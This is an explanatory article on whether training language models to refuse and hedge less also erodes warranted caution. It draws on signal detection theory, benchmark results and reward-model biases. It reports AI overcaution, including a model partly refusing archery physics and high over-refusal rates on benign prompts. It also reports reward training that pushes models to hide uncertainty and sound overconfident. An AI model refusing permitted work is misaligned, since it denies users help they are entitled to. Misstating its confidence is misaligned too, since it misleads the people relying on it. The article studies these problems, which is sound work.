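# Does training language models out of needless caution also weaken their warranted caution?

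## What is being trained out, and what should remain

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict text. Its behavior toward users comes mostly from a later stage of training, in which its developer reinforces some ways of answering and discourages others. Developers use this stage to teach models to refuse dangerous requests and to admit that they may be wrong. Models tend to apply these lessons too broadly, refusing questions that are safe to answer and attaching warnings to undisputed facts. Users complain, and developers train the models again to remove these habits. Whether this second round of training also weakens the caution people rely on is an open question. It is hard to answer because needless and needed caution are often expressed in the same words.

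*GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a ChatGPT model meant to refuse and caveat less than the previous one, includes an example of needless caution. A user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model, GPT‑5.2 Instant, replies that it can explain the physics but will not help anyone hit a real target at long range, since that could make a weapon more effective. It offers to work with made-up numbers or help with a game or story, and only then gets to the formulas. Archery is a sport and the formulas are in school textbooks, so this partial refusal protected nobody.

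Suppose the user had written that a neighbor sits on a balcony 150 meters away every evening, and that the arrow has to reach him. The model should refuse, even though the equations are the same.

Statements of uncertainty can also be needless or warranted. If a model says that a leap year has 366 days, it doesn't help to add that it could be mistaken and that the user may wish to consult a reliable source. For a rarely used drug, the same model might give the adult dose without qualification but add that it is unsure of the dose for small children and that a pharmacist should confirm it. This caveat is useful because a parent who reads it knows which dose not to rely on.

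A refusal, warning or statement of uncertainty is warranted caution if the risk of the request or the model's own chance of error justifies it, and over-caution if neither does.

### Four behaviors under one word

"Caution" covers at least four things a model can do, and what makes each of them right or wrong is different.

A refusal is declining to answer because the answer could do harm. Whether it is right depends on what someone could do with the answer, how likely the person asking is to do it, and how much the answer adds to what a search would find. Declining a request that is safe to answer is a false refusal, also called over-refusal.

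Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the necessary information or because the question has no answer. For example, a model should decline to guess what a stranger had for breakfast because it has no way to find out, even though a guess would put nobody in danger.

A model that hedges still answers, but it uses wording that lowers the stated confidence of a claim, such as "probably", "I am not sure" or "as far as I can tell". Whether a hedge is warranted depends on how likely the claim is to be false.

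A disclaimer states a limit of the speaker or the advice, as in "I am not a doctor". It easily becomes a stock phrase because it would be equally true before a good answer or a bad one. Some disclaimers do help, such as telling a user that the model has no access to live prices, so the user knows to look up the share price elsewhere.

These four can look alike in a response. "I can't help with that" may be a refusal or an abstention, and you can tell which only from the question. The four also don't always increase or decrease together. In the same announcement, OpenAI reproduces GPT‑5.2 Instant's answer to a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. The model named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which was from the previous offseason, with no hedge near the claim, and went on to several sections of confident analysis. This model had also balked at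 school physics, so calling it "too cautious" or "not cautious enough" would describe only half of the problem.

Filler, meaning text that could be deleted without the reader losing information, is a wider category than any of these. Much of it has nothing to do with caution. When a user asked why love was so hard to find in San Francisco, GPT‑5.2 Instant began by assuring the user that they were not broken. OpenAI calls that line unnecessary and unhelpful. It is harder to tell which hedges could be deleted, because the same sentence can be filler in one place and informative in another.

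### When a hedge is filler

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of a kind it gets right 95% of the time and 40 of a kind it gets right half the time. On average, it will get 3 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 wrong, for a total of 23 errors. The reader has time to check 40 answers.

| Where the model hedges | What the reader checks | Errors found, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the 40 shaky answers | Those 40 | 20 |
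| On all 100 answers | Any 40 | About 9 |
| Nowhere | Any 40 | About 9 |

The bottom two rows are the same. If every answer carries a hedge, the reader can't use the hedges to decide which answers to check first. A developer who deletes all 100 hedges removes at most a general reminder that the model is fallible, which a single notice at the top of the screen could provide.

Deleting hedges from the model in the top row, by contrast, reduces the number of errors the reader finds from 20 to 9. The deleted words may be identical in the two cases. The difference is whether the hedges were related to the model's errors, which nobody can see by looking at one answer at a time. The harm from such training therefore depends on how the model hedged beforehand, and is small if it hedged everything.

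Real models presumably fall somewhere between these rows. If the model hedged all forty shaky answers and thirty of the solid ones, about 31% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The hedges would still be informative, but the reader would have seventy answers to check. Training should remove the hedges on the thirty solid answers and keep those on the forty shaky ones.

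Researchers usually judge a model's stated confidence by its calibration, which is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated at 90% if nine in ten of the answers it calls 90% certain are correct. In the example, a calibrated model could put 95% on the sixty and 50% on the forty. A model that put 95% on everything would be overconfident by 45 percentage points on the forty, or 18 points averaged over all 100 answers. Models usually express confidence in words, and a word like "probably" doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage, so researchers often ask the model for a percentage or use the probability it assigns to its own answer.

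A model that attached 77% to every one of the 100 answers would also be calibrated, since 77 of them are right, but its reader would be no better off than with the blanket hedge. Discrimination, which is how well a model separates the cases that call for caution from those that do not, therefore matters as much as calibration. It applies to refusals as well as to hedges. The balcony and the archery range call for different replies, so a model that hesitates equally at both shows no discrimination between them.

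### How preference optimization works

Developers can change these habits in several ways. The most common family of methods is preference optimization, which trains a model toward answers that people or other models preferred in comparisons.

Each training example starts as a prompt with two answers, often both from the model being trained, and a rater picks the better one. For the archery question, one answer might open with a paragraph on what the model will not do, and the other might open by asking for the arrow's speed and weight. An archer would presumably pick the second.

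Raters cannot compare every answer the model will ever write. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score $r$. In the standard set-up the predicted chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

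Equal scores mean even odds. If A leads by one point, it should win 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then pushes up

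$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model and gets from comparisons to a changed language model in one step. Write $m_w$ for how far the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, and $m_l$ for the same change in the rejected answer. For each pair, DPO minimizes

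$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l)\big).$$

The quantity shrinks as the gap between $m_w$ and $m_l$ grows. Training can widen that gap by making the preferred answer more likely or by making the rejected answer less likely. If most of the rejected answers are cautious, cautious text becomes rarer.

The rater chooses between whole answers, normally without giving a reason. If a thousand pairs all concern safe questions and the answer without a warning wins every time, the data fit the rule "leave warnings out of answers to safe questions" and the rule "leave warnings out" equally well. To separate the two rules, the data would need pairs in which a warning is warranted and the answer that includes it wins.

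### What the developers want

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published descriptions of the behavior they are training toward. Neither company wants less caution across the board.

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. The guidance now rests on five values. OpenAI treats faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that minimizing harm means respecting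 firm safety boundaries while accounting for foreseeable consequences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the Spec, describes it as intended to cover all the reasons its models should refuse. By that standard, refusing for any other reason is a mistake, even if it sounds prudent. Similarly, in the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI also gives as many of its own instructions as possible the lowest level of authority, where context alone can override them, and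 says it does this partly to avoid being paternalistic.

In that 2025 version, OpenAI lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the damage when a model understands a task but still gets it wrong. Its examples of such errors include a wrong medication dosage. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notices, OpenAI added a section in August 2026 on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified how models should handle questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. A false premise is a standard reason for a model to abstain.

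It is harder to tell how the new Spec treats needless caveats, because OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI addressed caveats most plainly in its March announcement of GPT‑5.3 Instant, writing that the model should answer directly and without unnecessary caveats where a useful answer is appropriate. On the day it revised the Spec, OpenAI also updated GPT‑6 to make it more concise and less flattering for some ChatGPT users, according to release notes collected by Releasebot.

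People may well prefer a confident answer to an honest "I am not sure", so a style that follows their preferences could lead a model to hide its uncertainty. OpenAI limits this by saying that the model should not base its views on what it thinks the user wants to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The passage then describes a user who is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but the decision stays with the user. OpenAI wants to keep this kind of warning even though the user didn't request it.

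Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main complaint is that in many of the new examples several considerations all point to the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in a hard case. This gap matters for caution. Hardly anyone needs help with the leap year or the man on the balcony, and easy examples are least useful when a model has a real choice to make, such as how to respond to a chemistry question from someone who gives no reason for asking.

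Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more explicit about over-caution. Anthropic treats unhelpfulness as a real downside, even when it is justified, and lists familiar ways of being too careful: refusing reasonable requests over unlikely harms, adding needless caveats, moralizing when nobody asked, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. Anthropic also wants Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. For borderline requests, it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Claude should withhold some help even if only one asker in a million would misuse it, because the help is so dangerous, but it can give other help even if most askers mean badly, because they could do so little with it. The archery formulas belong in the second group.

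Models fall short of these aims. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that its later GPT‑5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec. It adds that some of the gain over older models is to be expected, because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained those older models. The overall score combines every kind of lapse, so a model could receive the same score by refusing too much or by refusing too little.

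### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 safe requests that sound dangerous and 100 that really are harmful. At the start the model refuses 30 of the safe ones and 95 of the harmful ones. The developer then trains against over-caution. (All the figures here are invented.)

One possibility is a threshold shift, in which the model becomes less cautious on safe and harmful requests alike. It is as if the model scored each request for danger and refused everything above a cutoff, and training raised the cutoff without improving the scores. Refusals of safe requests drop to 10, and refusals of harmful requests drop to 80. Similarly, the model that had hedged on forty shaky answers and thirty solid ones would stop hedging on the solid ones, but also on some of the shaky ones.

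Training may instead improve discrimination, the model's ability to tell safe requests from harmful ones. False refusals again drop from 30 to 10, but the model still refuses 95 of the harmful requests. Both developers say they want this result. A test that uses only safe requests cannot distinguish it from a threshold shift, because false refusals fall by the same amount in both cases.

Training may also change only the wording. The model still refuses the same 30 and the same 95 requests, but in one polite sentence instead of a paragraph of moralizing. Users may find it far less preachy even though it helps them no more often. This outcome is harder to isolate for hedges, because a hedge is itself wording, and changing it can also change which answers carry a warning. Replacing "I am an AI and may be mistaken, so please verify this independently" with "probably" changes only the wording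 if "probably" appears on the same answers. If it appears on fewer of the shaky ones, readers lose some warnings.

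## Measuring both kinds of error

A model may make fewer false refusals because its threshold for refusing has risen or because it has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Only a test that includes harmful requests can show which. Radar operators in the 1940s faced a similar problem. An operator who reported more aircraft than a colleague may have been better at spotting them, or only quicker to call a smudge on the screen an aircraft. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory to separate the two explanations, and it applies to refusals with little change.

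### A threshold on perceived risk

Suppose a model scores every request for perceived risk and refuses any that score above a threshold. The scores are imperfect, so a question about killing a frozen computer program may score higher than a polite request for a stranger's home address. Suppose also that the scores of safe requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve but with mean 2.

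With the threshold at 1.0, the model refuses 15.9% of safe requests and 84.1% of harmful ones. If training moves the threshold to 1.5 and changes nothing else, the model refuses only 6.7% of safe requests, which users will notice and like, but only 69.1% of harmful ones. To get the same drop in false refusals and still refuse 84.1% of harmful requests, training would have to separate the two curves until their means were 2.5 apart.

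| | Threshold | Distance between means | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 2.0 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Threshold shift | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| Better discrimination | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.7% | 84.1% |

Nobody observes the curves directly, but researchers can work back to them from the refusal rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas:

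$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $H$ is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84.1\%) = 1$. The distance between the two curves, $d'$, measures discrimination, and the criterion, $c$, measures the model's bias against refusing. In the table, the threshold shift leaves $d'$ at 2 and raises $c$ from 0 to 0.5.

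The formulas also give $d'$ for the invented model, whose refusal rate fell from 30% to 10% on safe requests and from 95% to 80% on harmful ones. Its $d'$ is 2.17 before and 2.12 after, so almost all of the change is in the threshold. If the model had still refused 95% of harmful requests, $d'$ would have risen to 2.93.

The effect of a threshold shift depends on how many requests are harmful. If 1,000 requests in every million are harmful, moving the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 removes about 92,000 false refusals and adds about 150 harmful answers, or one harmful answer for roughly every 600 false refusals removed. Most people would accept this if the harmful answer explained how to make a stink bomb, but hardly anyone would if it were a nerve agent. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so choosing a threshold also requires an estimate of the harm.

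### Safe prompts with harmful twins

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first benchmark for false refusals. It includes 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 in each of ten types, that use words also found in dangerous requests. These include questions about where to buy a can of coke, weapons in a video game, and a fictional spy's password. The researchers then made 200 harmful questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as by replacing a Python process with a person in a question about killing it.

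This is a clear example of paired evaluation, because a model that reacts only to the word "kill" must get one question of the pair wrong. Three of the researchers read the answers and sorted them into full refusals, partial refusals and full compliance, and the table shows the full refusals. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Harmful questions refused | $d'$ |
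|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| GPT‑4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

The last column gives the formula's result for these rates. The result is rough because one or two answers can change it noticeably when a rate is near 0% or 100%.

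Mistral 7B without a system prompt would have come first on the safe questions alone, although it fully refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful ones. GPT‑4 did best on the two sets together. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals of safe questions by nearly two thirds and its full refusals of harmful ones by two percentage points. Its $d'$ barely changed, so a threshold shift fits these numbers about as well as better discrimination does.

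A threshold shift can appear to reduce warranted caution this little because the harmful questions are blatant. Suppose their scores had a mean of 4 instead of 2. Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 would lower refusals of harmful requests from 99.9% to 99.4%, a drop that a 200-question test could easily miss. Among less obvious requests, with a mean of 2, the same shift lowers refusals by 15 percentage points. A developer who tests only blatant requests may therefore conclude that the shift did not weaken warranted caution.

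Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to overfitting on vocabulary. They think the models had probably seen words such as "killing" mostly in unsafe contexts during safety training. Llama 2 often identified a question as being about a game and refused anyway. This is fairly good news for developers, because the sentence itself contains the information needed to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, so developers don't have to change the threshold for refusal.

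XSTest has since become too easy to separate the better models from one another, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which uses answers from 81 models. A model that passes may still refuse safe questions that are longer or less obviously harmless, and Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result does not show that a model will do well in general.

### Harder prompts, but only safe ones

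Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, used models to write harder questions. They began with harmful prompts from existing datasets and extracted the people, places, objects and ideas in them. One model used these to write a prompt meant to sound harmful but be safe, and a second judged whether it was safe. The first model then revised the prompt in response. They kept a prompt only if at least one model from a separate pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. This produced 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. For the test set of 1,100, human annotators selected prompts that seem sensitive but that a model can answer safely given enough context.

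Among the 29 models tested, widely used ones such as GPT‑4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of these prompts. DeepSeek‑R1 complied with 88% and Mistral 7B with 82%. Greater size did not help models comply. A Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 78%, and one with 405 billion complied with 56%.

Every prompt in the FalseReject test set is benign, so the scores don't rank models by judgment, and a model that never refuses gets full marks. In the paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on general reasoning examples with no safety data. It gave useful answers to 97% of the FalseReject test prompts but responded safely to only 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, another public benchmark. FalseReject is useful for finding over-caution, but a developer needs a second benchmark to check whether reducing it also weakened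 warranted caution.

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark for health questions. It tested 30 models on 31,920 benign prompts close to the boundary of what is safe, on topics such as self-harm and medical misinformation. Models tuned for safety often refused up to 80% of the hardest prompts, and models specialized in medicine often gave up safety to be useful. The benchmark also grades "safe completion", in which a model gives general guidance but leaves out details that could do harm. This is the right answer to many questions about drugs or self-harm, and a test that counts only refusals and full answers would miss it.

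### What a correlation across models can show

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of error on a much larger scale. The researchers had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and then rewrite each one into five that only sounded harmful. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The rewrites that passed made up a set of 80,000 prompts, from which the researchers selected about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. They also assembled 600 harmful prompts from the rewrites that failed the vote. The safe and harmful prompts match by category but not sentence by sentence, so the pairing is looser than XSTest's.

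Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and found that models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The Spearman rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. They conclude that most models achieve safety through over-refusal, and that few are good at both refusing harmful prompts and answering safe ones.

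This is good evidence about how finished models differ from one another. It is weak evidence about what happens to one model when its developer trains it to refuse less. Take four models whose risk scores are equally accurate and whose developers chose different thresholds:

| Threshold | Safe requests refused | Harmful requests refused (means 2 apart) | Harmful requests refused (means 2.5 apart) |
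|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 69.1% |

At first the means are 2 apart, and the correlation between refusing safe requests and refusing harmful ones is exactly 1. Every developer then improves its model's discrimination without changing its threshold. All four models refuse more harmful requests but no more safe ones, and the correlation is still 1. So a correlation of 0.89 is compatible both with training that shifts thresholds and with training that improves discrimination. Real models also differ in size, training data and company policy, any of which could produce part of the pattern.

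Comparing successive releases from one company addresses the question more directly, although a new release usually changes much more than caution. The March 2023 version of GPT‑3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard safe prompts, and the January 2024 version refused 13%. The later version also refused only 62% of the harmful prompts, and Cui and colleagues say the improvement came at the expense of safety. They make the same judgment about Llama 3, which refused far fewer safe prompts than Llama 2. Google's Gemini models changed in the opposite direction. Version 1.5 Pro was much safer than 1.0 Pro but refused 88% of the hard safe prompts, up from 10%.

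The GPT‑4 models are an exception. They refused about as few safe prompts as the last GPT‑3.5 Turbo, but many more harmful ones. Shifting the refusal threshold alone cannot produce that combination, so the trade-off is not inevitable, at least when a developer can build a different and more capable model.

Gupta and Tanwisuth changed only the system prompt. They tested 13 models using prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. The prompts mostly moved the criterion, which averaged 0.30 when the prompt stressed refusing and 0.55 when it stressed answering. All 13 models moved in that direction. At these averages, a model with average discrimination would refuse about 81% of harmful requests and 7% of safe ones when the prompt stressed refusing, and about 74% and 4% when it stressed answering.

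The same researchers also varied how specific the instructions were. Some prompts only named a priority, others stated conditions, and a third group also said what to do when in doubt, such as refusing by default. The models became steadily more willing to refuse as the instructions became more specific. On average, though, they did not get better at telling cases apart, and $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

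The tradeoff varies between models, however. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for answers that were both helpful and safe, GPT‑3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more safe ones. Mistral Large refused about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more safe ones. Training changes a model's weights, which a system prompt does not, and may do more to improve the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. Still, if a model becomes less cautious and nobody has tested it on harmful requests, these experiments suggest that a reasonable first guess is that its threshold for refusing has shifted.

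### One score for two errors

Developers and buyers often want a single number that covers both kinds of error. The simplest is Youden's $J$, the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of safe requests it refuses. It is 0 for a model that refuses everything or refuses nothing, and 1 for a model that makes no mistakes.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) applies $J$ to requests for help with protein design. It contains 47 sets of three prompts that ask for the same task but differ in the target. In one set, the first prompt asks for a protein that binds to a common human receptor, the second for one that binds to a protein of the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third for one that binds to a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. The researchers call these tiers benign, borderline and dual-use, and compute $J$ from the benign and dual-use prompts.

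The 19 models refused between less than 1% and about 95% of the prompts, but models that refused more often did not always have a higher $J$. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, at 0.79, but ranked seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's $J$ was 65% lower than that of earlier Opus versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Measuring only its refusals of dangerous targets would not have revealed this.

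$J$ is also imperfect because it changes with the threshold. In the two-curve model, it falls from 0.68 to 0.62 when the threshold moves from 1.0 to 1.5, even though the language model tells requests apart equally well. A small drop in $J$ after training may therefore reflect a threshold shift with no loss of discrimination. Publishing both refusal rates is safer because readers can then calculate whichever summary they prefer.

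Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduces a Safety Index covering 56 models, the most recent attempt at a common standard for measuring both errors. The index combines five evaluations, including one adapted from OR-Bench and another designed to test whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first.

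The weighting matters a great deal to a developer trying to reduce over-caution. Suppose correct refusals of harmful requests counted double in a plain average (the real weights may differ). The model in the two-curve example would score 84 with its threshold at 1.0 and 77 at 1.5, although it makes less than half as many false refusals at 1.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise its score to 85, even though it would then refuse 31% of safe requests. With equal weights, 1.0 would be best. Artificial Analysis justifies the emphasis by the severity of the harms. That makes sense for child abuse material or weapons that could kill thousands, but much less sense for everyday questions about medicine or law.

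The index leaves out most everyday questions. Artificial Analysis restricted the first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omitted bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. This avoids many arguments about labels. But training against over-caution probably has its largest effect on requests near the threshold, and many of those are in the omitted areas. A model could therefore become careless with those requests and keep an excellent score.

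### Disputed labels and unreliable judges

All these rates depend on someone deciding which requests were safe. One prompt labeled safe in OR-Bench asks for "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered". The asker may be worried about burglars, or may be hiding money from a spouse in a divorce. The prompt presumably counts as safe because it includes the word "legitimate", although the researchers had told the model that wrote it to avoid giveaways like "legal" and "safe".

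Cui and colleagues checked their three voting models against expert labels. The vote passed 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Since at most a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, they estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed are mislabeled. That is about 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the entire hard subset. The researchers chose the hard prompts because leading models had refused them, and models are more likely to refuse a prompt that is harmful. Mislabeled prompts could therefore be much more common in the hard subset, and some of the "false" refusals there may be correct.

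RefusalBench has the opposite problem, because $J$ counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. These prompts come with a legitimate research context, and a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 prompts that openly ask for something harmful and have no protective purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused these prompts at least 95% of the time, and three refused about 1% of the time.

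A person, or more often a model, must also decide which answers count as refusals. Röttger and colleagues compared their own labels with two automatic methods. The first searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal. By this method, GPT‑4 refused 13% of safe questions, compared with 8% in the human labels, even counting partial refusals. The second method used GPT‑4 as the judge. It missed most partial refusals and declined to classify 11 answers because they were too unpleasant. Both methods were accurate enough to rank the models roughly correctly, but not to measure a change of a few percentage points after training.

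Gupta and Tanwisuth relied on a small Llama model that saw only the answers. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 answers (69%), and most of the disagreements involved safe help. Their three strongest models, including GPT‑6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each answered only 28 to 30 of the XSTest questions. The finding about the criterion is more secure than any single model's score because it held in every model.

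Scoring rules also differ in how they treat safe help. Suppose a user asks how to hurt someone and the model offers ways to calm down instead. Under the XSTest rules, an answer that offers only alternatives is a full refusal. Under Gupta and Tanwisuth's rules, safe help is not a refusal, so the model has failed to refuse a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues count it as a success in FalseReject's three-way score. If a developer trains its model to redirect people instead of refusing outright, the XSTest rules will show no change, Gupta and Tanwisuth's will show a loss of safety, and FalseReject's score will show the model to be as safe as before.

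Some refusals come from a content filter around the model rather than from the model itself. Every refusal that Weidener and colleagues recorded for Anthropic's models on the 15 openly harmful prompts came from such a filter. A filter protects users regardless of what the model has learned, but it also hides the effect of training. A model could lose all of its own caution on these prompts and the measured refusal rate would still be 100%.

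### Hedges and disclaimers

Most of these benchmarks treat caution as a matter of refusing dangerous requests. Brahman and colleagues took a wider view in *The Art of Saying No* (2024), which introduced a benchmark called CoCoNot. It contains about 1,000 requests that a model should not simply carry out, in five groups:

- incomplete requests, such as a question with a false premise or too little detail
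- unsupported requests, which need something the model cannot do or cannot know, such as reporting today's news without access to it
- indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer
- humanizing requests, which ask the model about feelings or experiences as if it were a person
- unsafe requests

CoCoNot tests both refusal and abstention, and its separate contrast set contains similar requests that the model should answer. A developer can therefore use CoCoNot to check whether a model that has stopped refusing safe questions has also started answering impossible ones. Brahman and colleagues found that models handled some of the less studied categories of requests badly, with GPT‑4 complying with as many as 30% of requests it should not have.

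CoCoNot still measures whether a model complies, and provides little information about how confident an answer sounds. Tests that detect hedges have the same limitation. In RefusalBench, 16% of all answers helped only in part and added explicit caveats, and nine of 18 leading models often responded this way to dual-use prompts. The main refusal rate does not count these as refusals. The finer scale records the caveats, but it does not show whether the claims with caveats were more likely to be wrong than the rest, which would make the hedges warranted.

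None of these benchmarks tests both warranted and needless refusals, hedges and disclaimers together. Such a test might ask several questions about a single drug. The model should hedge when giving a dose for newborns that rests on thin evidence, but not when giving the well-established adult dose. It should add a disclaimer about today's price if it cannot look it up, but not when explaining how the drug works. It should refuse to say how much would kill a relative unnoticed, but answer a parent who asks how much is dangerous. Without such a test, a developer who reduces all three kinds of caution in one update has to combine refusal benchmarks with separate measures of calibration, which use different questions and judges.

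## What raters and reward models penalize

Benchmarks test a model after training, but what it learns about hedging depends on the people, reward models or other language models that judge its answers during training. These judges may penalize empty hedges, and they should. A model will keep its warranted caution only if they also give some credit to informative hedges.

### A comparison the rater cannot check

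Suppose someone asks when the bridge in a small town opened. One answer is "It opened in 1887", and the other is "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1892". The rater comparing them has never heard of the town and has no time to look up the date.

When raters can't tell which of two answers is right, choosing the unhedged one is a sensible guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. Suppose these rates hold independently for the hedged and unhedged answers in each pair. Among 1,000 pairs with exactly one right answer, the unhedged answer is then right in about 726 and the hedged one in about 274. Suppose also that raters, unable to tell which is right, pick the unhedged answer 70% of the time.

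| | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer is right (274 pairs) | 192 | 82 |
| Plain answer is right (726 pairs) | 508 | 218 |

Raters chose the plain wording 70% of the time in both rows, so a reward model trained on these choices can only learn to score plain wording ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher, whether or not a hedge is warranted.

Reinforcement learning then applies this gap to every answer. If developers measure distance from the starting model with the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, a fixed gap multiplies the odds of plain wording by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, or about 5.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. A model that used to hedge half of its shaky answers and a tenth of its solid ones would now hedge about 16% and 2%, which is a threshold shift in hedging instead of refusals.

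Better-informed raters would not necessarily help. Raters who knew every right answer, and cared about nothing else, would pick the plain answer in 726 of the 1,000 pairs. A reward model that could not itself tell which answer was right would learn a gap of 0.97 points from them, slightly more than before. The gap exists because the hedges are informative. If hedged answers were wrong no more often than plain ones, the same raters would split evenly and the reward model would learn no penalty at all. (The real effect is probably smaller than this, since the error rates pool different questions, and two answers to one question are likely to be more alike.)

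### Mild dislike in people, strong dislike in a reward model

The best-known evidence on real raters is dated because it concerns models from 2023. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined four preference datasets used to train OpenAssistant's open reward model. Uncertain wording appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident wording such as "I'm certain" was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, annotators chose uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty and have no matching bias toward certainty.

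These differences are small. By the first pair of figures, a text with uncertain wording had about a 53% chance of being the rejected one. Annotators may have rejected some of these texts because the answers were wrong, not because of the wording. When the same researchers asked nine language models to mark their confidence on exam questions, 32% of the uncertain answers were right, compared with 53% of the confident ones.

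The tendency was slight in the human data but far stronger in the reward model's scores. The researchers gave the model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" together with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and averaged the scores over 30 common openings. Plain openings scored 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. By the standard formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain openings means that the plain version should be preferred more than 99% of the time. The openings contained no answer, though, and a reward model may give extreme scores to fragments unlike anything in its training data.

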